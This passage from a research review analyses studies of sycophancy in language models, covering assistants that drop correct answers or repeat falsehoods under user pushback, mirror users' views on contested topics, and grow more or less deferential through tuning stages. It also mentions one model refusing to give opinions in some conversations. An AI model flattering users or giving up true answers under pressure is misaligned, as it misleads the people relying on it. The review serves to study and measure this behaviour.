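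The published results don't show which products these failures came from. The report gives climate-knowledge scores for all 33 models it tested, but Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that it names only two of the 15 models in the pushback experiment and gives no results by model. Illingworth therefore ran 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims and the same three kinds of pressure. None of the assistants changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini opened every reply by repeating that the claim was false. ChatGPT stopped saying that the claim was false in five of its nine conversations, and in four of those, it stopped when told that the user was a climate scientist.

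Nine conversations per product is a very small sample, and Illingworth used the free, signed-out version of ChatGPT, which may not behave like the paid one. Still, the pattern is nearly the reverse of the UNESCO result, where most concessions came before anyone claimed expertise. The questions may explain part of the difference, since assistants can probably hold their position more easily on three well-known climate myths than on a large set of detailed facts.

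### What repetition should count for

Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M also found that models resist at first, but that enough pushback can get a chatbot to repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat. They presented the study at EMNLP, a language-technology conference. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Tianyu Jiang: "The first time you present a crazy idea, it will say no." Jiang says the models give up after a few more turns.

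The threshold account from earlier in the report is consistent with both this and the UNESCO finding. A model's margin on a detailed climate fact is narrow, so one objection is often enough to change its answer, while its margin on the shape of the Earth is very wide, so several pushes have to add up. Repeated objections from the same user should not add up, however. In the earlier example, where users object to 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the first objection justifies a push of 1.39. Somebody who has objected once will probably object again whether or not he is right, so his second objection is hardly evidence and justifies a push close to zero. A model that treated each repetition as new evidence would add 1.39 every time. The tuned model in that example, with a margin of 4.58, would then keep its answer through three objections and change it at the fourth.

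This kind of failure doesn't show up in a test with a single challenge. University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026) similarly reports that an assessment of seven models found weaknesses under conversational pressure that one-off interactions might miss. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and DeepSeek, which found that some were more susceptible than others to a user's misleading nudges.

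### One-sided arguments on contested questions

A model that changes its position on a contested question is not necessarily making a mistake, because there is no correct answer to abandon. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 30 historical, political and religious questions, with and without a list of three to seven arguments for one side. Each argument was a single plain sentence without false information. The study sampled 50 responses to every question and recorded the majority position, so chance variation between responses should have little effect on the results.

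The arguments moved the models towards the favoured viewpoint in most settings, and no model moved towards the opposite side in any setting. When the models had to answer "I agree" or "I disagree", Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the favoured viewpoint on 1 of the 30 topics without arguments and on 13 or 14 with them, depending on the layout. On most topics, though, the models kept their initial position.

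How the arguments were presented sometimes mattered as much as the arguments themselves. One version of the prompt gave them in a paragraph, and the other told the model that it had already agreed with each of them in turn. Gemma 3 4B changed its position on 3 topics with the first version and 12 with the second. Mistral 7B changed its position on more topics with the first version, so telling a model that it has already agreed with the arguments does not always make it more likely to accept the conclusion.

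To test whether the content of the arguments mattered, Cisneros-Velarde replaced them with arguments from other questions. In the setting where Gemma's agreement had risen by 14 topics, it now rose by only 2 to 4. Cisneros-Velarde concludes that the effect comes mostly from the content and not from sycophancy. The control doesn't quite support that, because five arguments against a policy give reasons to oppose it and also reveal which answer the user wants, and the swap removes both. A model that ignored the reasoning and simply sided with the user would show the same drop. A better control would use bad arguments for the same side of the same question.

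### Conceding to whichever side the user takes

Another approach is to argue both sides of a claim and see whether the model agrees each time. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, from abortion and a wealth tax to free will and vaccines. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided, for five turns each time. The user kept asking for the assistant's opinion in half of the conversations and argued without asking for it in the other half. A Qwen model then judged which position the assistant took in its last reply.

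An assistant *mirrors* the user on a topic if it ends up endorsing the claim with a user who supports it and rejecting the claim with a user who opposes it. The table gives the share of topics on which each assistant mirrored the user and the share on which it kept the same position with both users.

| Assistant | Mirrors when asked (%) | Mirrors when argued with (%) | Keeps a position when argued with (%) |
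|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 60.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31.6 | 23.7 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7 | 36.8 | 55.3 |
| Grok 4.2 | 44.7 | 63.2 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.6 | 65.8 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3 | 76.3 | 21.1 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 50.0 | 78.9 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 60.5 | 86.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1 | 86.8 | 10.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 78.9 | 89.5 | 10.5 |
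| Qwen3.5-397B | 65.8 | 92.1 | 5.3 |
| Sabiá-4 | 60.5 | 92.1 | 7.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2 | 94.7 | 2.6 |

The median rises from 50% when the user asks to 79% when the user argues. Each figure is based on only one conversation per topic and role, but chance can't explain the pattern. If the verdicts were random, assistants would oppose both users about as often as they followed both, but in the debates ten of the 13 assistants never opposed both.

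When users argued with Gemini 3.1 Pro, its rate of mirroring rose by 66 points. The share of topics on which it kept a position fell by 21 points, and the share on which its verdicts showed no clear pattern fell by 42. Much of the rise therefore seems to come from topics on which Gemini had no settled view, so the result only partly fits Nogueira and colleagues' description of opinions collapsing under argument. Llama 4 Maverick, which refused to answer in 30% of the conversations where the user asked for an opinion, changed in a similar way.

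When Nogueira and colleagues changed the model playing the user, its skill at arguing seemed to matter only where the assistant already had an opinion that the user had to change. An assistant that started out neutral followed weaker and stronger debaters alike. This would be expected if a neutral assistant barely favors either side, so that any argument is enough to move it, but it also means that the high rates of mirroring are poor evidence that good reasons persuade the assistant.

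The models' answers to scientific questions depended heavily on how the user spoke. When users asked for an opinion, nearly all the large models kept to the scientific consensus on climate, evolution and homeopathy, even when the user rejected it for five turns. When users argued instead, some models shifted toward the user's position on vaccines, climate and evolution.

The assistants had little reason to concede to both sides on abortion and the death penalty. They had seen the standard arguments many times in training, so seeing them again should change little, much as with a repeated objection. By contrast, a reasoner who knew only the forceful case made in each conversation might fairly lean towards it both times. The judging may overstate the problem, however. In the debates, the judge assessed whether the assistant conceded the user's arguments, pushed back or stayed balanced, and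 an assistant that grants several good points without being asked for a verdict may appear to endorse the conclusion.

Steadiness is not always a good sign. On 21% of topics, Haiku 4.5 argued against whichever side the user took, more often than it mirrored them. Always contradicting the user, like always agreeing, doesn't involve weighing arguments. Haiku is the least sycophantic assistant in the table, but its ranking depends on the test. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic task, it nearly always gave way to a fairly confident opposing opinion when it showed no working.

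Haiku and Kimi K2 show that mirroring isn't inevitable. Nogueira and colleagues also take them as proof that it is a training outcome that developers can mitigate, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Size doesn't explain the differences between models in any simple way. The table contains four pairs of larger and smaller assistants from the same company, and no smaller assistant mirrored the user in debate more often than its larger counterpart. Post-training may well explain the differences, but the companies have not said how it differed within each pair.

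### Scores without training records

After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It already published system cards describing its safety testing for major launches. A sycophancy score in a system card would measure how one version responds to one set of challenges, but it would reveal very little about the effect of post-training. Suppose a company reports that its new model abandons 10% of correct answers under pushback, down from 30% for the previous one. The drop could come from longer training on the same data, added examples of an assistant standing firm, a base model with wider margins, or a rewritten system prompt.

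According to TWiT.tv, the University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes to address sycophancy since its researchers ran their study. If newer assistants turn out to hold their positions more firmly under pushback, the content of their post-training could explain it, whether the amount went up or down.

Even if developers disclosed the amount of post-training, comparing released assistants could still hide its effect on sycophancy. OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, so a model that fails a sycophancy test goes back for more work. Training affects the model's behaviour, but the behaviour also helps determine how much training it gets. A developer whose model began as very sycophantic might need three extra rounds of training to reach the same score as a rival that needed none. Comparing the finished models would then suggest that the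 amount of post-training had no effect on sycophancy, even though the extra rounds had greatly reduced it in the first model. Only the scores of intermediate versions would reveal this, and companies that sell assistants rarely publish them.

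## Base models compared with tuned versions at different sizes

Many developers publish both a base model and a tuned version of it, often at several sizes. The two models share an architecture and a pretraining run, which removes many of the differences that make comparisons between companies' models hard to interpret. But such a pair shows a model only before and after post-training, and a base model may not handle a test designed for assistants. Studies of these pairs have also reached conflicting conclusions.

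### Early results from Google and OpenAI models

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* reported in 2023 that agreement with users grew with both size and tuning. It used the questions from Perez and colleagues' 2022 study, in which a simulated user states a view before asking about it. In Google's PaLM family, increasing model size from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised the rate at which answers matched the user's view by 19.8%, and increasing it to 540 billion raised the rate by another 10.0%. Instruction tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate by 26.0% on average, more than the increase to 62 billion parameters did. When the user's opinion was removed from the prompt, the models showed no preference for the answer that would have matched it.

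Yao and colleagues cite a 2023 rerun of the language-research questions in which OpenAI's models behaved differently. Its base models agreed with the user close to half the time at every size, as they would by guessing. Two later tuned models agreed more than 90% of the time, but an earlier tuned model of similar size agreed only about 60% of the time, so even in this early comparison the effect depended on the tuning method.

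The PaLM paper suggests that larger models may be better at working out which option expresses the user's view, which could explain some of PaLM's rise in agreement with size. A small base model that can't do this will agree about half the time, and its answers will look like independence from the user's view. This doesn't explain why OpenAI's largest base models also stayed near half, so Google's and OpenAI's pretraining data probably differed in some way that affects agreement.

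The PaLM study also tested models on false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Nearly all the tuned models rejected the sums when no user endorsed them, but all tended to accept them when a user claiming to be a professor of mathematics did. Large tuned models can therefore defer on facts they know, but the published test included no base models, so it doesn't show that tuning taught them to. In preliminary experiments, the same researchers saw no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT or Google's Bard. This may be because of hidden instructions in the prompt or additional fine-tuning data, and if it was the fine-tuning, more tuning reduced agreement.

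### Fifty-six models and thirteen kinds of pressure

De Marez and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, covering 56 open-weight models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a factual question with two options, the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The researchers averaged over both orders of the options and kept only items on which the model favored the correct answer without pressure. The model also had to answer the question correctly at least once in 20 free-form attempts, and on the typical retained item it was right 19 times. A model that flipped to the wrong option was therefore usually abandoning an answer it could give reliably.

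Eight of the 13 manipulations endorsed the wrong answer. The other five were the controls described earlier, which endorsed nothing and had almost no effect. Across all models, an expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers, a random person's testimonial 46%, a bribe 33% and a majority opinion 21%. The user's own opinion flipped 17% when the user was very unsure and 47% when the user was very sure.

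De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of models, each a base model and a tuned version of the same size, on their worst-case flip rates, meaning the rate under whichever manipulation damaged each model most. The tuned version was more robust in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. The tuned version's advantage was statistically reliable among the larger pairs (p = 0.006 on a simple count of wins and losses) but not among pairs below 7 billion parameters (p = 0.77).

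Tuning made some models below 7 billion parameters less robust, typically raising their worst-case flip rate by about 42 percentage points, while the typical improvement was only 9 points. A researcher who tested only small models might reasonably conclude that tuning makes models compliant, and one who tested only large models might conclude the opposite.

If a company tunes its small models differently from its large ones, an apparent effect of size is partly an effect of the difference in tuning. De Marez and colleagues' comparison can't separate the two effects.

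### Where the benefit came from

On items that both versions of a model initially answered correctly, the flip rate fell from 23.3% in base models to 16.3% in tuned ones. The drop came mainly from a wider margin, which grew by a median of 10.75 in log-odds, multiplying the odds of the true answer by about 47,000. Pressure moved tuned models 2.67 further than base models, which partly offset this benefit.

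After the rescaling described earlier, which divides each quantity by the spread of a model's own margins, the gain in margin was still 1.10 standard deviations. The difference in push shrank to 0.15 standard deviations in the tuned models' favour, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.49. On this scale, tuned models start clearly further from the wrong answer than base models, but there is no evidence that they respond to pressure more or less.

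Tuning raised the odds 47,000-fold but prevented only 7 flips in every 100, because most of the increase went to answers that were never at risk of flipping. The flip rate depends on the answers that pressure can only just overturn. When the pressure was a bribe, the tuned models kept 327 answers that the base models had given up but gave up 301 that the base models had kept, so the flip rate fell by only 0.7 points even though the median answer had become much safer. Tuning reduced the flip rate more when the pressure was an authority's endorsement (6.3 points) and most when it was a user's stated belief (9.1 points).

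The two quantities also help explain why small models are different. Between the smallest and largest model in a family, the typical margin grew by 2.88 for base models and by 7.68 for tuned ones. At 2 billion parameters or fewer, tuning added only a modest margin, and it made models *more* sensitive to pressure even after rescaling. When De Marez and colleagues simulated flip rates with base and tuned models given the same average margin and push at each size, about 80% of the interaction between size and tuning disappeared.

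The results for larger base models were harder to interpret. Flip rates hardly changed with size, yet the largest base model in a family ended up favouring the correct answer more than the smallest did on 81% of items. Increasing the size helped on many items and hurt on others, and a flip rate only roughly reflects the difference between the two.

A wide margin isn't necessarily good. The study pushed models only away from true answers, so it can't show whether tuned models also became harder to correct. De Marez and colleagues warn that training meant to reduce overconfidence might narrow the margin and make models easier to mislead without changing their accuracy, so accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the problem.

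### Many observations, few models

The comparison on identical items shows a 7-point drop across 28,704 paired observations, which come from only 87 questions and 23 pairs of models. How certain the drop is depends on whether one treats the observations, the questions or the model pairs as the sample.

De Marez and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data at random and recalculating the result. Redrawing the questions gave an interval of 5.2 to 8.9 points for the overall drop, so the same 23 pairs would very probably show a benefit on new questions of the same kind. They also redrew the pairs of models to test whether tuning would benefit other models, and the overall drop was no longer reliable. The average depends on how many badly harmed small models a particular draw includes, because a few of them can cancel many modest improvements. Of the separate kinds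 of pressure, only the improvement against users' beliefs remained reliable in this test.

The second calculation is the relevant one for a question about post-training in general, because the number of models is what counts, as it is in comparisons between companies. Even that calculation may be too optimistic, since the 23 pairs come from six families, and models in one family often share data and methods.

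### Base models that almost never followed a cue

Gupta and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared answers with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact, or worked examples with wrong labels. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cue's answer with it. Four of the five base models produced 0.2 to 3.9% as many flips as their tuned versions, while Qwen2.5's base model produced about one and a half times as many as its tuned version.

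Those percentages compare *numbers* of flips, and most of the base models had far fewer chances to flip because they initially answered far fewer questions correctly. The table converts the published counts into rates. It includes only pairs in which the model ended on either the correct answer or the cue's answer. The last two columns cover only the cue in which a user suggests an answer.

| Family | Pairs, base | Pairs, tuned | Flips, base (%) | Flips, tuned (%) | User's suggestion, base (%) | User's suggestion, tuned (%) |
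|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,173 | 12,686 | 0.3 | 46.9 | 0.5 | 33.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,987 | 16,458 | 1.6 | 31.7 | 1.8 | 14.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,437 | 11,290 | 6.6 | 49.8 | 8.4 | 36.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3,707 | 11,046 | 7.6 | 64.7 | 7.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,248 | 15,583 | 54.4 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 13.2 |

Using rates narrows the gap considerably for Mistral and OLMo 2, but a large gap remains in every family except Qwen2.5, so the way of counting explains only part of the result.

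Some results suggest that the four resistant base models were not really taking the test. Two of the cues are sets of worked examples that point towards a wrong answer, one through wrong labels and the other through a misleading pattern. Pretraining teaches models to continue patterns, so a base model ought to be vulnerable to both. But Llama's base model followed them in only 2 of 1,527 pairs, while its tuned version followed them more than half the time. On another small set of questions, all four base models had identical results, with no flips and 81 answers kept.

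A model could produce such results by giving the same letter whatever the prompt contains. If it always answered A, it would be correct whenever A was the right answer, and no cue would change its answer on those questions. The published counts aren't enough to confirm that this happened, but they fit this explanation better than the idea that four separately trained models all resist misleading examples.

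The total also combines different kinds of behaviour. One of the seven cues is an earlier wrong answer that the assistant appears to have given, and the model counts as flipping if it repeats that answer. OLMo 2's tuned version did so about 99% of the time. Repeating the answer is an error, but it is closer to stubbornness than to giving way. Of the seven cues, only the user's suggestion directly tests deference to a user.

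### The Qwen2.5 exception

Tuned Qwen models wrote some of the text used to train Qwen2.5's base model. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), these models also scored the pretraining text for quality and sorted it by subject, and reward models filtered the synthetic text. Reward models therefore influenced the training of a model that nominally had no post-training.

If the base model picked up an assistant's habits from its pretraining data, comparing it with the tuned version measures only the additional effect of official post-training. Gupta and colleagues mention the tuned models' role as a possible reason for Qwen2.5's unusual results, but their comparison can't test this explanation.

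Other evidence supports at least the first half of this explanation. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and checked whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models always answered when given the bare question, while Llama and DeepSeek models answered more reliably with a suitable template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the models on questions joined to their answers, and they describe the resulting base models as similar to models that have already had SFT.

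Qwen2.5's data may have taught it to defer, or may only have taught it to answer the test's questions. In the second case, the other four base models would also follow cues if they received prompts they could use, and Gupta and colleagues' comparison would be fair only for Qwen2.5. In Qwen2.5, tuning *reduced* the flip rate from 54% to 24%, and from 25% to 13% when the cue was a user's suggestion, which agrees with De Marez and colleagues. To separate the two explanations, researchers could pretrain two models that differ only in whether their data includes text that tuned models wrote or selected, then give both the same cues.

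### Traces of deference before tuning

A base model could register a cue internally without changing its answer. Gupta and colleagues looked for this with what they call a base-probe. They sorted prompts by whether the tuned model flipped or resisted, then gave the same prompts to the base model and tried to use its internal activity to tell the two groups apart. They scored the result on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

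Some separation could arise because the tuned model flips on harder questions. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the test on prompts without the cue and treated the difference as the cue's effect. This difference was small in the four resistant base models, between 0.01 and 0.09. The tuned models' scores were 0.20 to 0.31 above those for a random direction. The researchers conclude that tuning makes the signal three to five times as strong.

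That ratio compares unlike quantities, because the base models' scores are measured against prompts without cues and the tuned models' scores against chance. For a user's suggestion alone, the average score was 0.70 in the base models and 0.83 in the tuned ones, against 0.54 for base models without the cue. With both measured from chance, the base models had about 60% of the tuned models' signal for this cue, but very little for most of the others. The base models apparently registered the user's suggestion even where they did not act on it.

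Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, examined how a stated opinion changes a model's answer. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They ran each question with and without a wrong opinion, copied one head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how much of the shift towards the wrong answer this undid. In tuned Llama 3.1 8B, they found that one group of heads in the earlier layers carries the opinion, which then redirects a second group in the later layers that retrieves the answer.

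Much of this arrangement was already present in Llama's base model. The base and tuned models shared seven of their ten most influential opinion heads and nine of their ten most influential retrieval heads. The heads' effects in the two models had a correlation of 0.68 across all the early heads and 0.96 across the late heads. Retrieval heads were almost equally strong in both models, but the tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

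Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the opinion heads but does not create them. The evidence that it amplifies them is the weaker of the two. The comparison uses the ten heads that are strongest in the tuned model, which favours that model, and the slope over all early heads suggests a smaller increase, of about a third. The measure is also each head's share of the total shift, so it could be higher in the tuned model even if the opinion shifted that model no further overall than the base model.

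To compare the base model with the tuned one, Chen and colleagues dropped the chat template for the base model. They also replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)", because a base model has no settled convention about who "I" is. The tuned model got the new wording too but kept its template. They selected questions on which a model switched to the stated answer, so the study shows how models defer but not how often. The analysis needed such questions for Llama's base model, yet that model followed a user's suggestion in only 2 of 412 pairs in Gupta and colleagues' test. The simpler prompt evidently brought out behaviour that Gupta and colleagues' prompt did not.

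### Why the two large comparisons disagree

The choice of models can't explain the conflict between De Marez and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues, because both teams tested Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5. De Marez and colleagues report that tuning harmed the smallest Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 models and helped the larger ones. Gupta and colleagues used Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 7 billion, both well above the sizes at which De Marez and colleagues found harm.

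De Marez and colleagues compared flip rates on items that both versions of a model had answered correctly, while Gupta and colleagues counted every question that each model got right on its own. A tuned model that answers four times as many questions correctly is probably less confident in some of the additional answers, and those are the easiest to overturn. This would inflate the tuned models' flip rates, but it can't explain why the base models' flip rates are near zero.

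The number of options matters because the studies differ in how they handle a model that favors one letter regardless of the question. Suppose a base model always prefers the letter A by 3 in log-odds. In De Marez and colleagues' test, its margin is +3 when the correct option is A and −3 when it is B, so the preference averages out to zero. Gupta and colleagues' questions usually had more options, and they did not average over different orders. In their test, the same model would get every question whose answer is A right and keep its answer under every cue, which would look like knowledge and resistance to cues.

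When a question has more than two options, a confused model may also switch to a third, which Gupta and colleagues don't count as a flip. They report elsewhere that OLMo 2's base model flipped on 5.3% of the pairs it knew, compared with 7.6% in the table. The difference implies that the model abandoned the correct answer without adopting the suggested one on roughly 30% of the pairs it knew, so its flip rate understates how often it gave up correct answers.

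The most obvious possible explanation is prompt format. De Marez and colleagues gave base models plain text and tuned models their usual chat format. Gupta and colleagues gave both the same prompts, prepared for the tuned model. Identical prompts keep the text constant but not each model's familiarity with it, while separate formats keep familiarity constant but change the text.

An unfamiliar prompt format can ruin a base model's performance. Liu and colleagues found that one Qwen2.5 mathematics model averaged 38% on five benchmarks with no template, 26% with Qwen's own template and zero with a template from DeepSeek. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 base model produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. It recommends showing the base model a few examples in a matching format, which neither of the large comparisons did.

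The chat template can't be the whole explanation, though. Yao and colleagues tested four of the five families that Gupta and colleagues used, with up to four options per question, and ran base models both with and without a chat template. In both formats, base models moved towards a stated claim, and tuned models flipped less often than their base versions because they had wider margins. Yao and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results can be reconciled because flip rates and pushes measure different things, but the studies also disagree about flip rates.

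One remaining difference is how the prompts end. Yao and colleagues, like De Marez and colleagues, always finish with "Answer:", which makes a letter a natural continuation even for a base model. Gupta and colleagues describe asking for a single letter and reading the next token, with no such lead-in. Without it, a base model may simply produce a default letter. Rerunning the base models with the lead-in added to Gupta and colleagues' prompts would be an easy way to test this.

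For now, De Marez and colleagues' result is the better guide to how tuning affects deference on factual questions, at least for models of 7 billion parameters or more. Yao and colleagues' control runs add some support at larger sizes. Tuning widened the margin at every size they tested, which included Qwen2.5 at up to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 at 70 billion.

The result doesn't extend to capitulation, because De Marez and colleagues used single prompts and Gupta and colleagues left out an "Are you sure?" task that didn't suit their method. Chen and colleagues found that when a user named a different answer after tuned Llama had replied, mostly the same opinion heads activated as before. When the user challenged the reply without naming another answer, a largely different set activated, and some of these heads seem to suppress the original answer. Chen and colleagues did not look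 for them in the base model. A base model could therefore have most of what it needs to follow a stated opinion but lack whatever makes an assistant retreat when a user expresses doubt.

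## Models followed through each training stage

Comparing a base model with its finished version can't show which stage of post-training changed its behavior. Some developers publish a checkpoint after every stage, and three studies from October and November 2026 used these checkpoints to test models after pretraining, SFT and preference training, and again at release. Their conclusions look incompatible. Yao and colleagues attribute deference to pretraining and capitulation to post-training. Yang and colleagues find that most sycophancy is in place by the end of SFT, and Huang and Cai find that most models already capitulate before post-training begins.

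### Following a claim and abandoning an answer

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice datasets. The checkpoints cover OLMo 2 at four stages, Tülu 3 at three, and the base and released versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. (Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1's base model.)

They first tested whether tuning changes whom a model follows. For each checkpoint, they ranked 16 sentences by how far each one moved the model away from a correct answer, then checked ten comparisons, such as a specialist professor against a stranger who is almost always wrong. The direction was the same for base models and their released versions in 196 of 200 cases. However, most of the ten comparisons were between clearly different sentences, and tuning did reorder the middle of the ranking.

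Base models, though, leaned only slightly towards credible sources. An opinion from a professor or the user moved them about 1 further in log-odds than a sentence that merely mentioned the option, and an opinion from the unreliable stranger moved them about as far as the mention did. The effect of post-training depended on the recipe. It raised this difference for the professor and the user to between 2 and 4 in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but hardly changed it in Llama 3.1 or Tülu 3.

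After a bare challenge to their answers, the three base models that still gave usable replies abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers at every level of margin, except for Qwen2.5's narrower-margin answers. They abandoned almost none of the fifth with the widest margins. Released models abandoned more than half of their narrowest-margin answers and between 6% and 52% of their widest-margin ones. Every tuned checkpoint abandoned answers more often than its base model did at the same margin, so the wider margins that tuning produces can't explain the difference.

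The effect of each stage depended on the recipe. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint had the highest capitulation rate at every level of margin, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, the rate rose through SFT, DPO and the final stage.

The study includes a neutral request for a final answer, but its rates for the bare challenge are raw and do not subtract the changes that such a request would cause by itself. The exception among the four datasets was the one with two-option questions, where base models did not reliably keep their answers.

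Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. Tuned checkpoints followed "I think the answer is B" on 12 to 52% of the questions they knew when it came before the question, and on 61 to 100% when it came after their answer. GPT-4.1 did the reverse in debates with other models, where it followed views it read before answering but seldom changed an answer it had given. The instruction account of capitulation would explain this difference, since only a user's objection can be mistaken for an instruction.

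For most recipes, a wide margin no longer kept models from giving up an answer. OLMo 2 gave up all of the fifth of its answers with the widest margins at every stage of post-training. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct gave up nearly all of theirs, and the Tülu 3 checkpoints gave up between a third and three quarters. Qwen2.5 Instruct, by contrast, gave up nearly all of its answers with the narrowest margins but only about a quarter of those with the widest, fewer than its base model did. Post-training therefore doesn't necessarily make models concede indiscriminately.

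### The effect of size

Yao and colleagues repeated the single-prompt tests on Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 14, 32 and 72 billion. Larger base models were not much firmer. Their typical margin stayed between 2 and 5 at every size, and with plain prompts Llama's 70-billion-parameter base model had a smaller margin than the tuned 8-billion-parameter version (3.5 against 5.0). The push from a user's plain opinion did not shrink with size either, moving Llama by 2 to 4 in log-odds at both sizes.

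Larger models were more discriminating about sources. A user's opinion was 0.5 more effective than a professor's in the smallest Qwen2.5 base model and 0.5 less effective in the largest. No base model, whatever its size, discounted a source described as nearly always wrong. The discount was only 0.2 in the tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but 3.6 to 4.3 in the larger tuned versions, enough to cut the odds of the claimed answer at least 36-fold. At least in this family, models seem to learn something about credibility from scale and tuning together that they don't learn from either alone.

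The larger models were not tested in conversation, so the finding that post-training adds capitulation comes only from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Huang and Cai offer some evidence from above that size. They planted true and false verdicts on 240 factual claims and measured how much more often models flipped after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. The table gives that difference in percentage points, using plain speaker labels.

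| Base model | Base | Tuned versions |
|---|---:|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | Tülu 3: 12; Meta's Instruct: 22; Hermes 3: 25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 | Tülu 3: 13; Meta's Instruct: 9; Hermes 3: 16 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 39 | Instruct: 50; Think: 68 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 35 | Instruct: 29; Think: 33 |

All five small tuned models capitulated more than their base models, and all five large ones capitulated less. With chat templates, the small models still capitulated more, but two of the five large models capitulated slightly more than their base models and one was unchanged. De Marez and colleagues found a similar interaction between size and tuning for deference, though here the direction changed at a larger size. The general claim that post-training makes models capitulate may therefore hold only for small models.

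### Scores at each stage of three open recipes

Yang and colleagues tracked SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion) through training using three published benchmarks. SycEval measures the share of rebuttals backed by an argument that make a model give up a right answer. The opinion test from Perez and colleagues measures how often a model agrees with a user's stated views. ELEPHANT scores whether a model giving personal advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The figures in the table are percentages, and higher figures mean more sycophancy.

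| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
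| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine rows, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's. Preference training raised the score in only four rows, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy and that developers should examine the data they choose for pretraining and SFT.

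The 92% figure doesn't show what SFT added. On SycEval, every SFT checkpoint scored lower than its base model, although SmolLM3's score had fallen even further in mid-training and rose again during SFT. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user would score 50%, so the excess over 50% is more relevant. By that measure, Tülu 3 had 83% of its post-DPO agreement at the end of SFT, and OLMo 3 had 68% of its final agreement. Over half of OLMo 3's total rise on this test came in its last stage, RLVR, and is hard to attribute to either raters' preferences or example answers.

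The order of the stages also matters, because preference training always came after SFT, which had already brought some scores close to the maximum. SmolLM3 sided with the user on 92% of opinion questions before preference training, so that stage could not have raised the score much, whatever its data rewarded.

ELEPHANT's averages also hide large changes in both directions. On the benchmark's Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, DPO made OLMo 3 avoid direct guidance 18 points more often and accept the poster's premise 17 points less often. It made Tülu 3 avoid direct guidance 16 points more often. The average in the table leaves out both measures. Including direct guidance would turn Tülu 3's small fall at DPO into a rise of about 2.5 points, and preference training would then have raised five of the nine scores instead of four.

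### Mathematics, medicine and the direction of the change

SycEval's overall score combines two very different results. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of challenges that made the model give up a right answer, then the percentage that made it correct a wrong one. In the second case, the user argues for the right answer, again with invented support.

| Model and questions | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
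|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
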